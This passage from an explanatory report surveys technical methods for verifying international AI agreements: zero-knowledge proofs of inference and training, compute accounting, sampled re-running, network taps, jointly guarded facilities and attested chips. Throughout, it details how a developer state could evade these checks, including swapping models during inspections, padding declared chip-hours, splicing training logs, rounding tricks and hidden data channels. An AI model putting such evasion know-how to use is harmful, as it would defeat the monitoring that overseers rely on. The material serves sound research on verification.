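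In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated a host replacing the tungsten rings in a harmless test object with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, a simple statistical test missed the fake less than 1% of the time. It also flagged 5% of genuine items, which the inspectors would measure again. *Nature* published the protocol in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues showed experimentally that such detectors can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition.

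The comparison shows only that two objects match. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that everything the host presents could match because every container is empty. An empty container would let almost all the neutrons through, so the host would preload almost nothing, and every detector would still finish at about 1,000. The reviewers saw no way to do without a template that the inspectors already know to be real.

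The protocol's designers were aware of this. Glaser and colleagues propose picking templates at random from sites where the host has deployed its weapons, then keeping them under a strict chain of custody. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, explain that a warhead taken from a missile on a surprise visit is probably real because the host's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. They suggest comparing warheads taken from several missiles. The host and the inspectors would then guard the template jointly. According to Marleau and colleagues, the template would have to be present at every later measurement, so the inspectors would lose confidence in it if it ever left their custody.

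The warhead method's security thus comes partly from zero knowledge and partly from physical safeguards, namely a surprise visit and a guarded box. An AI inspection could use similar safeguards. B could arrive without warning at a data center that serves A's users, have a trusted device commit to the weights in use, and use that commitment as the template for its test. A needs a good model there to keep its users, just as it needs real warheads on its missiles.

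This argument is weaker for AI, though. Replacing a warhead in a missile takes time and equipment, but A could load a harmless model just before the inspectors enter and restore the real one when they leave, losing only a few hours of good service. A can also copy a model easily, so finding one genuine model on a server doesn't show that A has no other. And a model that only A's army or its own researchers use may never run on a server that B knows about. B would therefore need to monitor the deployed model continuously.

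### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list "ensuring the correct model is evaluated" as a separate problem from keeping the test secure for both sides. They propose running the model in a TEE and checking that the code and weights are the same in the test as in deployment or training. The code matters because the same weights can behave differently with other instructions or filters. They expected simple versions to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a state.

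Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording, for instance, that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular input. This would catch A loading the tested model and leaving it idle, because the certificates for the answers would name another model. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

A could still delete an embarrassing certificate or run the chip without making one. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the approved software always records what the chip does, and A can't remove it without leaving traces, the certificates would be complete as well as genuine. The software would also have to detect weights that A has disguised, perhaps as ordinary data, which Baker and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem in 2025.

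B may not trust the chips at all, especially if A or one of its allies made them. The alternative in the same report is a network tap that both states have vetted and that records a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The states would analyze the recordings on secured computers, so that B learns only whether the recordings fit A's declaration. How to show from such traffic that the machines ran the declared work and nothing else is still an open problem.

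More simply, inspectors could send questions to A's public service and see whether the answers fit the tested model. But A might recognize the inspectors from their questions or internet addresses and route them to the harmless model. The check would also miss any model that A does not offer to the public.

### Compute that nobody declared

Certificates and taps cover only the machines they are attached to. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, propose compute accounting to find undeclared work in a known data center. In this method, A shows that its verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation.

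Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If B can verify 6.6 million of those, 600,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needs 2 million chip-hours would not fit into the unexplained hours of one month, but it would fit into those of four. The accounting therefore has to be accurate over the whole period that A might be willing to take.

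A can also hide work by exaggerating how long its declared jobs take. If a job needs 500,000 chip-hours and A declares 700,000, A can use the other 200,000 for undeclared work. To detect this, B would need to know how fast the job should run and how much power it should use. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the chips' measured power use with an estimate of what the job should use, but they list making that estimate as another open problem. They also limit most of their methods to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, because smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error.

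A hidden data center has no meters, so B has to look for it by other means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses satellite images, infrared sensors, electricity use, customs records, bank transfers and whistleblowers, along with ways to evade each. A could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, put the data center inside a power plant, buy chips through shell companies or limit how many people know about the site.

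Scher and Thiergart think tracking advanced chips is more reliable than searching for buildings. Few companies make the chips, and a search for one huge site could miss the violation because several small data centers may be able to train a model together. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none leave.

They could also check a sample. Suppose the manufacturers' records show that A received 100,000 chips, and A has moved 3,000 of them to a secret site. If B picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that A can produce all of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, provided A has no time to fetch any from the secret site. But the records are also an input, and they would not include chips from a factory that A never declared. Wasil and colleagues therefore include inspections of chip factories among their methods.

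Whistleblowers and interviews with staff may be especially valuable here, because they don't depend on anything A has chosen to declare. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues also conclude that A could probably get around chips, taps and sensors until substantial further research is done.

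No combination of these methods can prove that A has hidden nothing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the parties will have to decide how large an undeclared training run they must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. He compares this to the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

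## Mathematical proofs that a model was run or trained as claimed

Even if B knows that A has committed to the weights it deploys, in the test case A can still run a different model on B's questions and report that model's answers. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out without showing B the weights. The most useful kind here is the SNARK, a short proof that is quick to check and that some verifiable FHE schemes also use.

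### Checking a product without redoing it

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, and in the 1970s Rusins Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose one small layer of A's model multiplies its weights, W, by a matrix X whose columns each encode one of B's questions.

| W | X | A's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 10, 8 |
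| 3, 5 | 2, 6 | 22, 33 |

The 33, for example, is 3 × 1 + 5 × 6. To check all four numbers at once, B picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and adds 3 times the first column of X to 7 times the second. This gives a single column with entries 3 × 4 + 7 × 1 = 19 and 3 × 2 + 7 × 6 = 48. B multiplies W by this column and gets 2 × 19 + 1 × 48 = 86 and 3 × 19 + 5 × 48 = 297.

Merging the columns of A's answer in the same way has to give the same two numbers, and it does: 3 × 10 + 7 × 8 = 86 and 3 × 22 + 7 × 33 = 297. If A had reported 30 instead of 33, B would have got 276 instead of 297.

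For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product. But for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes three million multiplications, while the usual way of computing the product takes a billion.

A has to give its answer before B picks the random numbers. If A knew they would be 3 and 7, it could change the 22 to 29 and the 33 to 30. The errors would cancel, since 3 × 29 + 7 × 30 is also 297. If A doesn't know them, and the arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/p.

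### From a neural network to a short proof

B needed to know W for this check. When the weights are secret, A has to do most of the work and convince B that the work was done correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the techniques that most current systems use.

A commits to its weights, runs the model, and then commits to the intermediate results. It writes the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The calculation of 33 above becomes 3 × 1 + 5 × 6 − 33 = 0.

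Some steps are hard to express as additions and multiplications. One common example is replacing every negative number with zero and leaving other numbers unchanged. For each such step, the two sides agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and A proves that every pair it used is in the table. The table for this example would include (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2).

A large model produces too many equations for B to check individually. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about many numbers to a claim about one. Suppose A has committed to 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17.

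- A splits the numbers into the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 7) and sends the subtotals, 8 and 9. B sees that these add up to 17.
- B picks a random number, 10, and A merges the pairs by adding 10 times their difference to the first pair. This gives 3 + 10 × (2 − 3) = −7 and 5 + 10 × (7 − 5) = 25.
- B doesn't know the pairs, but it knows from the subtotals that the merged numbers must add up to 8 + 10 × (9 − 8) = 18. A sends −7 and 25, which do.
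- B picks another random number, 4, and merges these two into −7 + 4 × 32 = 121.

B now only has to check that the four committed numbers, merged with 10 and 4, give 121. Some commitments let A prove this without revealing the numbers.

If A had claimed a total of 20, it would have had to send false subtotals, perhaps 8 and 12. The next pair would then have to add up to 48, so A would have to lie about that too. Unless B's random numbers happen to hide the lie, A ends up with a final value that contradicts its commitment. A sum of about a million numbers takes only 20 rounds. (B learns some subtotals in this simple version, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with further random numbers.)

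A and B don't have to exchange messages. A can take the random numbers from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, and it can't predict that hash before it makes the commitments. The proof then becomes a single file. Kang and colleagues point out that third parties can use such a proof to settle a dispute without having taken part in the computation. State C could therefore check A's proof for itself.

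### What the proof establishes

A valid proof of inference, which is the running of a trained model, shows that the committed weights produce this output from this input in the agreed architecture. The architecture is the model's layout, such as the number and type of its layers. B usually has to know the architecture, which A may dislike. Baker and colleagues counted this lack of secrecy as a drawback in 2025.

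The proof does not show that the model is powerful. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps the declared architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that make most of the computation pointless. For example, a layer with 1,000 rows and columns has a million weights, but if A sets all of them to zero except a 10 by 10 block, the layer does only as much useful computation as one with 100 weights. A can still honestly prove that it ran this model. B should therefore not treat the tested model's size as evidence that A's users get the same model.

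B also has to trust the software that checks the proof. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted the inputs to a revised version of the public code for zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024. The program rejected both damaged files and altered intermediate results, but it accepted the proof when they changed only the values of the weights, because the code did not tie those values to the claim. They describe this as a limitation of the code, so the mathematics may be fine. But an inspector who relied on that program would not have known which weights A had used.

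### Adding the data and the update steps

To prove that it trained a model as claimed, A has to show how it obtained the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, 5, and should learn to turn 2 into 8. It multiplies 5 by 2 and gets 10, which is 2 too high. A standard training rule multiplies this error by the input, which gives 4, and subtracts a fixed fraction of the result from the weight. If the fraction is a quarter, the rule subtracts 1 and the new weight is 4.

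A can express this step as four equations:

- 5 × 2 = 10
- 10 − 8 = 2
- 2 × 2 = 4
- 4 × (5 − new weight) = 4

It must also prove that the 2 and the 8 come from the dataset it committed to, that the previous step ended with a weight of 5, and that the next step starts with 4.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers proofs about the further training of an existing language model. According to the paper, a developer could not swap in a forbidden training example, skip or reorder updates, or change the declared settings and still produce a valid proof, except with negligible probability and within the tolerance for rounding.

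Once A has proved how it trained the model, B can ask further questions about the committed data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors can later request the result of any agreed function of the dataset and the weights. For example, B could learn how many training documents mention a particular pathogen without reading any of them.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines a proof of training as one that shows a developer followed "some public algorithm", so the developer would normally have to disclose its training method. An AI company may guard that method as closely as its weights.

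The term "proof of training" can also refer to a much weaker guarantee. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose title stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, leaves out the training steps by design and proves only how well a finished model scores on data the auditor chooses. The computation needed for the proof therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but B learns nothing about how A trained the model or how much compute that took.

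### Proving time, proof size and model size

In 2022, Kang and colleagues produced the first such proof for a network that classifies full-sized photographs. For the most accurate version of MobileNet v2 they tested, proving the classification of one image took 41 minutes, and checking the proof took 10 seconds. These times don't include committing to the weights, which takes about as long again.

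Proofs of training came a little later. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first for deep learning. In 2024, the Kaizen system took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image network with 10 million parameters.

Newer systems handle language models. *zkGPT* covers GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove a whole generated answer at once instead of proving the growing text again for each new token. The table combines their figures with those that Xia and colleagues and Liang and colleagues collected from other papers.

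| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, 2022 | MobileNet v2 | One image | 2,458 s | 6 kB |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 kB |
| *zkGPT*, 2025 | GPT-2 | One pass | 21.8 s | Not given |
| Gailly and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 generated tokens | 60 s | About 13–18 MB in later tests |
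| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million | One training step | 882 s | 1.63 MB |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | 249 s | Not given |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | 1.1–1.5 billion | Score on 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB |

VeriLoRA trains only a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Liang and colleagues estimated the proof time by adding up measurements of the proof's main operations, using made-up numbers in place of real weights, and did not time a complete proof. For a model with 13 billion parameters, their estimate was 131 seconds.

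Reported times for the same system also vary a lot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues estimate about 25 minutes for a model of that size, based on measurements of one layer with different code and an older chip, the A100.

Proving is much slower than running the model. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 249 to 341 times for a layer of zkLLM. VeriLoRA's developers reported a slowdown of about 1,000 times, but Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times on a model with 7 billion parameters. At the longest input, checking the proof took 40 seconds, much longer than the fine-tuning step itself, so in this case the proof keeps A's weights secret but saves B no computing time.

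Memory is another obstacle, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes in total. The work fits on one chip only because the program processes one layer at a time.

Spreading the work over many machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Gailly and colleagues reach 1,855 tokens per minute this way, compared with 174 for GPT-2 on one machine. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer of a small model, so different machines can prove different layers.

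The company Attestable claims to be far ahead of all these systems. It reports proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100 chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not re-run the test and Attestable had not said which proof system it used. Without knowing the proof system, B could not tell whether the proofs are sound.

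Frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training one takes millions of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, find that earlier proof systems only handle models of up to around 13 billion parameters. They also quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. If better methods cut the factor to 1,000, it would still cost $100 billion.

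A faster check is possible if A gives up some secrecy. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals those along a path through the network. But a client that holds only a commitment to the model must also see the weights on that path, so B would learn a little more about A's model with every check.

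### Rounding

Most of these systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the deployed model performs. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values but are awkward to express as equations between whole numbers. Developers therefore round the weights first. Kang and colleagues use 8-bit weights, which can take only 256 values.

Rounding a model's numbers can change its answer. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request if 0.54 + 0.54 is greater than 1.06. The sum is 1.08, so it complies. If every number is first rounded to one decimal place, the model compares 0.5 + 0.5 with 1.1 and refuses. A developer could truthfully prove that the rounded model refuses, even though the deployed model complies.

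Real systems use finer steps than this. Xia and colleagues report that 12-bit rounding closely preserves the output of small language models, and the difference may not matter for an average score over many questions. But A might choose weights that become harmless when rounded. B can avoid this problem by requiring A to deploy the rounded model.

Training is harder to prove because small differences can build up over many steps. With floating-point numbers, even the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,001. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the gap acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove that the chips performed particular operations. They propose a system that would prove the floating-point calculation directly.

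### Secret questions and undefined properties

The model owner's machine needs access to everything it makes a proof about, including the tester's questions. A zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights from the tester, but the owner can still see the test.

Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to the weights before the auditor reveals the test data. A can still keep the questions and train its next model on them, so B needs new questions for each test. To keep a test secret permanently, B would have to combine the proof with encrypted computation or a multiparty protocol, which would make the process even slower.

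A proof also requires a statement that a computer can evaluate, and nobody has a formula for "safe". Liang and colleagues let the auditor choose a score instead, such as how toxic the model's answers are or how differently it performs for two groups of people. They caution that a certificate is evidence about "a specific, public property" and not a general guarantee of safety. If B's questions fail to bring out a dangerous skill, A can prove that a dangerous model got an excellent score. Someone still has to decide which questions to ask and what score is good enough.

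### Proving only the steps that matter

Zero-knowledge proofs currently require too much computation to cover a complete training run, and critics often reject them for AI governance for this reason. But an inspector may need proof of only a few steps, which requires much less computation.

South, for example, proposes using these proofs to certify the test results of secret models. A multiple-choice test needs one pass through the model per question. At zkLLM's speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions for a model with 13 billion parameters would take about nine days on one chip, or just over two hours on 100 chips.

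Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips, has 405 billion parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to size, the same test would take about 7,000 chip-hours, which Meta's chips could supply in under half an hour. This is a rough extrapolation, since the published systems in the table have not gone beyond 13 billion parameters and memory could become a problem. Still, it suggests that proving one important test would take little computing time compared with training the model.

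B can also ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, provided A commits to its answers before learning which ones B will pick. In a protocol by Kang and colleagues, a customer receives ordinary answers first and then demands proofs for some of them. If 5% of a large batch of answers are false, a random sample of 72 has about a 2.5% chance of including none of the false ones. Kang and colleagues estimate that 72 proofs cost about $12 for their smallest image model.

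The same idea works for some claims about training. Suppose A submits a training log in which a quarter of the steps never took place. If B picks 20 steps at random and asks for proofs, the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But 20 random proofs would almost certainly miss a single false step in a run of a million, such as one where A secretly replaced the weights. B would therefore also need proofs of particular steps, especially the start of the run and the test of the final model.

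Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose having the developer prove only a sample of its training steps. The developer commits to its method, data and starting weights in advance and publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. An auditor then picks which steps the developer must prove. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because the chips would have to perform additions in a fixed order. The estimate excludes the cost of making the proofs, and nobody has yet measured the full system.

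They list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, all of which matter for current frontier systems.

It also needs a witness outside A's control, because A could otherwise publish consistent hashes for a run that its chips never performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a network tap for this, much as Baker and colleagues do.

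## Re-running samples, neutral facilities and attested hardware

Repeating a piece of state A's work takes about as much computation as the original, while proving it in zero knowledge can take thousands of times as much. State B could therefore check A's records by having a computer redo randomly chosen parts of the work. But that computer needs A's weights and data in readable form. Neither state will accept a computer the other controls, because A wants to keep its weights and data secret and B wants results it can trust. They would have to guard a computer together or rely on chips that attest to the code they run.

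### Redoing a few steps

The earlier model has a single weight and should learn to turn 2 into 8. This time the weight starts at 0, and the training rule uses a fraction of an eighth. The model outputs 0, which is 8 too low, so the rule adds 8 × 2 ÷ 8 = 2 to the weight. The next three steps bring the weight to 3, 3.5 and 3.75.

A saves the weight after each step and commits to the list 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, along with the training data and the rule. B then picks a segment at random, say the one from 3 to 3.5. A gives the data for that segment to the jointly guarded computer, which checks the data against the commitment, repeats the step and compares its result with 3.5. B learns only whether the two values match. In a real training run, a segment might contain hundreds of steps.

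If a fraction f of the segments is false and B picks k of them, the chance that B catches at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of the segments are false, the chance that 300 picks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so B catches A about 95% of the time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calculates that B would need about 3,000 picks to catch A as often if only 0.1% were false.

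The formula does not include the total number of segments, so 300 picks protect B about as well in a record of 10 billion segments as in one of 10,000. If the record has a million segments, B redoes only 0.03% of the work. B can also spread its picks over time. If A falsifies 1% of its records every month and B makes 100 picks a month, B has a 63% chance of catching A in the first month and a 95% chance within three.

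As with sampled proofs, re-running randomly chosen steps would almost certainly miss a single false step in a long record. Suppose A secretly trained another model and inserted its weight, so that the list reads 0, 2, 3, 7, 5.5. The step from 7 to 5.5 follows the rule, so only the jump from 3 to 7 is false. Baker and colleagues suggest checking every segment for such splices with tests that need little compute, for example by looking for abrupt changes in the weights. Here, the jump of 4 stands out after steps of 2 and 1.

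### How A could prepare a false record

A must commit to its record before it learns which segments B will check. Otherwise, A could run those 300 segments honestly and invent the rest. B's choice must also be unpredictable. If B picks the segments in advance on a computer that A has hacked, A can read the list before it commits. B could avoid this by rolling dice after the commitment arrives.

Other states might suspect B of picking segments that help A. They could take part in the selection by each committing to a random number. Everyone would then reveal the committed numbers and use their sum to select the segments.

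The record must also be complete, because B cannot pick work that A never recorded. Re-running must therefore be combined with compute accounting or network taps.

Even a perfect match does not show that A trained the model as claimed. A could submit a "training" program that reads the next weight from the data file. The computer would run it, get 0, 2, 3, 7, 5.5 and report that everything matched. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish two requirements: running the declared work must produce the declared results, and it must be impractical to produce such a record without having done the work.

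They list several ways to meet the second requirement, most of which draw on earlier research by others. B could check that the program follows the standard training method, in which every change to the weights comes from the model's errors. The rules could require random starting weights and a random data order, so that A cannot arrange the data in advance to steer the model toward weights A already has. B could also test whether each saved version of the model remembers the data it saw most recently, as models normally do.

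These defences are rules of thumb with limited experimental testing, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks may get around them. A fixed random order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. Re-running therefore provides weaker evidence than a cryptographic proof of the same steps, where a false step has only a negligible chance of going undetected. But a cryptographic proof about A's deceptive program would also be valid, so B has to examine the program with either method.

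### When honest chips disagree

Different types of chip may add the same floating-point numbers in different orders and so round them differently. The re-run might therefore produce 3.4999 where A honestly recorded 3.5.

B could accept small differences, but A could then exploit them. If B tolerates a difference of 0.01 per segment, A can push a weight by 0.01 in its preferred direction in each of 1,000 segments, for a total of 10 unless later training undoes some of the change. A very strict tolerance causes false alarms instead. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails the comparison, a check of 300 segments raises at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

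A better solution is to remove the variation. For inference, Baker and colleagues suggest recording the seeds of all random number generators and using whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't matter. They also suggest re-running entire batches, the groups of requests that a chip processes together, because how some models handle a request depends on what else is in its batch.

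Cankaya argues that A can keep using floating-point numbers if it records the chip type, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and recording it takes a single number. Another computer can then add everything in the original order, even if it uses different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter model, using software not yet optimized for speed.

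Some mismatches will remain, for instance because a cosmic ray flips a bit in a chip's memory. If this happens during the re-run, the mismatch disappears when the computer repeats it, but an error from A's original work stays in the record and looks exactly like a falsified segment.

B can distinguish falsification from a hardware fault by taking more samples. If A has falsified 1% of its record, B will very probably find more false segments in another 300 samples, but a single hardware fault will not recur. A single splice would not recur either, so B would still have to investigate any mismatch that could hide one. Cankaya recommends that the states agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Without such a procedure, A could blame every failed check on a malfunction.

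### From snapshots on chips to network taps

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme that uses re-running to enforce rules on AI training. It adapts "proof-of-learning", a 2021 method for showing that someone trained a model. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.

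Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer must supply the hash of a matching transcript, and the two sides check that retraining from the transcript would have produced the weights in the snapshot. The snapshots tie the record to what physically happened on a chip, so A can't submit the transcript of a harmless run that never took place. But B has to trust the chips to take the snapshots.

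Baker and colleagues reduce this dependence by repeating the work on separate, secured computers and by collecting evidence with sensors outside A's chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, would similarly have states install simple verification devices in data centers and build a separate data center that both sides have verified. The report assumes that A may spread its training over many small sites and that the rules may cover secret military work. Even so, it concludes that rules on computation in data centers, which are not verifiable today, could become verifiable with about five years of serious effort.

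Cankaya's working draft relies least on shared trust in chips, because it assumes that rival states will not manage to build a processor they both trust. A network tap hashes the data entering and leaving a group of A's servers and sends only the hashes to B. A glass fibre splitter, simple enough to inspect under a microscope, gives A a copy of everything the tap sends, so that A can recompute the hashes and check that the tap is not leaking anything else.

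B can later choose some of the hashes and demand a check. A must then bring the matching data into a sealed room in its own data center, or it fails the check. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the work, and the result leaves the room only if it is the same on every cluster.

B therefore relies on its own cluster for integrity, since a false "match" cannot leave the room unless that cluster agrees. A's cluster protects A from a false accusation in the same way. Either state can block a result by making its cluster disagree, but this would trigger an investigation.

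Redoing AI work quickly takes powerful chips, and B may not have any that it trusts. In Cankaya's design, a simple device that B does trust gives a fast chip the inputs but not A's claimed result, then compares the chip's result with A's. Without the expected answer, 3.5, a compromised chip would have to do the calculation to produce it. This protection may be incomplete, because A supplies the inputs and could hide the expected answer in them for a chip it has tampered with. B would be safer repeating some of the work on unrelated hardware.

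Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become efficient enough, and the same sampling formula would apply. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could already prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof succeeded, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's answers broke the rules.

### A data center that both states guard

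A neutral data center is meant to replace the trusted person in the ideal model with machines and guards. In the test case, A would bring its weights and B its questions. The machines would compute on unencrypted data, so they would not need HE and could run at normal speed. They would report the score and erase everything else. Secrecy would come from guarding the premises and strictly limiting what may leave them.

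Both states would verify integrity by reading the program and checking that the machines load that version. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, openly published hardware designs and taking apart a random sample of devices. As in cut-and-choose, the supplier doesn't know which devices the other side will examine.

Inspection has limits. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering its chemical composition during manufacture, without adding any circuits. The change was almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also reports that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One of their systems, CIVET, which analyzes radiation measurements from a warhead and shows the inspectors only whether it passes, is far simpler than an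 AI cluster.

Baker and colleagues describe a division of labor that reduces how much each side has to trust the other's chips. B provides its own machines, guards them and runs them under A's supervision, so it can believe the result. A controls the space around the machines, including every cable and exit, and searches the staff when they leave, so it can be confident that its weights stay inside. A metal enclosure may also be necessary to block radio signals.

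How much information can safely leave depends on the secret. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B come to about 6.5 trillion bits, so a hidden channel that leaked 1,000 bits per second would need about 205 years to transmit them. The same channel would leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. Cankaya warns that even a few bits can matter in such a room.

The official result can also be a hidden channel. B's machine could be programmed to fail some checks and pass others, revealing one bit each time, much as a client's reactions can leak an encryption key. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a limit to the number of failures and investigate once it is reached.

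The states also have to decide where to put the facility. Cankaya prefers a room inside each of A's data centers, so that sensitive data never leave the site, but every additional room is another place that could leak. A single shared site would require A to transport its data there. If the site is on B's territory, B could seize it while A's weights are inside. A neutral country would be safer for A, though its government could also seize the site or come under pressure from B.

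A could reduce this risk by making sure that the machines erase its data after each check. Cankaya describes filling a computer's memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen parts of it. If the random data take up all the available space, the computer can return the correct parts only if it has overwritten what was there before. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives.

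Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in 2024 and recommended starting work on it early. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, but their forecast also depends on years of serious effort. The difficulties are mostly physical security and politics. Once such a facility exists, testing a large model in it should be no harder than testing it elsewhere, which is a major advantage over computing on encrypted data.

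### Chips that sign what they run

Attested hardware offers secrecy and evidence of integrity in one device. The maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. When a program loads into the chip's trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware hashes the code and signs the hash.

In the test case, A and B first agree on a program that runs the questions through the model and releases only the score. Each state computes the program's hash for itself and compares it with the one the chip signed. If the hashes match, A sends its weights and B its questions, encrypted so that only this program on this chip can read them. The chip keeps them away from the computer's owner and all other software, then signs the score.

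The signature shows which program the chip loaded, but not that the program is free of errors. It also doesn't identify the weights unless the program hashes them and includes the hash in the signed result.

With attested hardware, secrecy and integrity both depend on the chip's maker and on physical protection of the chip. Current devices are not built to resist states with physical access. If A extracts the signing key, it can run any program on an ordinary computer and sign the hash of the approved one. B would then send its secret questions to A and receive a false score. Running FHE inside the attested chip, as Argos does, would at least keep the questions secret.

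Rival states may also distrust each other's chipmakers. Baker and colleagues still see a long-term advantage in building verification into AI chips, because the chips handle the code and data directly and could leave the smallest margin of error. But replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

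### The OpenMined demonstration

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a small trial of this arrangement in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic played the role of State A, and the institute played State B.

Both organizations used public material in place of real secrets. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Each organization kept its material on its own server and provided a made-up version with the same format. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the test program without seeing the protected material.

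Both organizations then reviewed the program and signed it. They sent the model and the questions over encrypted connections to an H100 chip with a TEE in Microsoft's cloud. Services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft checked the attestations. The program ran the questions through GPT-2, and only the researcher who had started the test received the results. The system then shut down and deleted what remained.

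The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so most of the time went on preparing the program and agreeing to run it. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the TEE at less than 5%.

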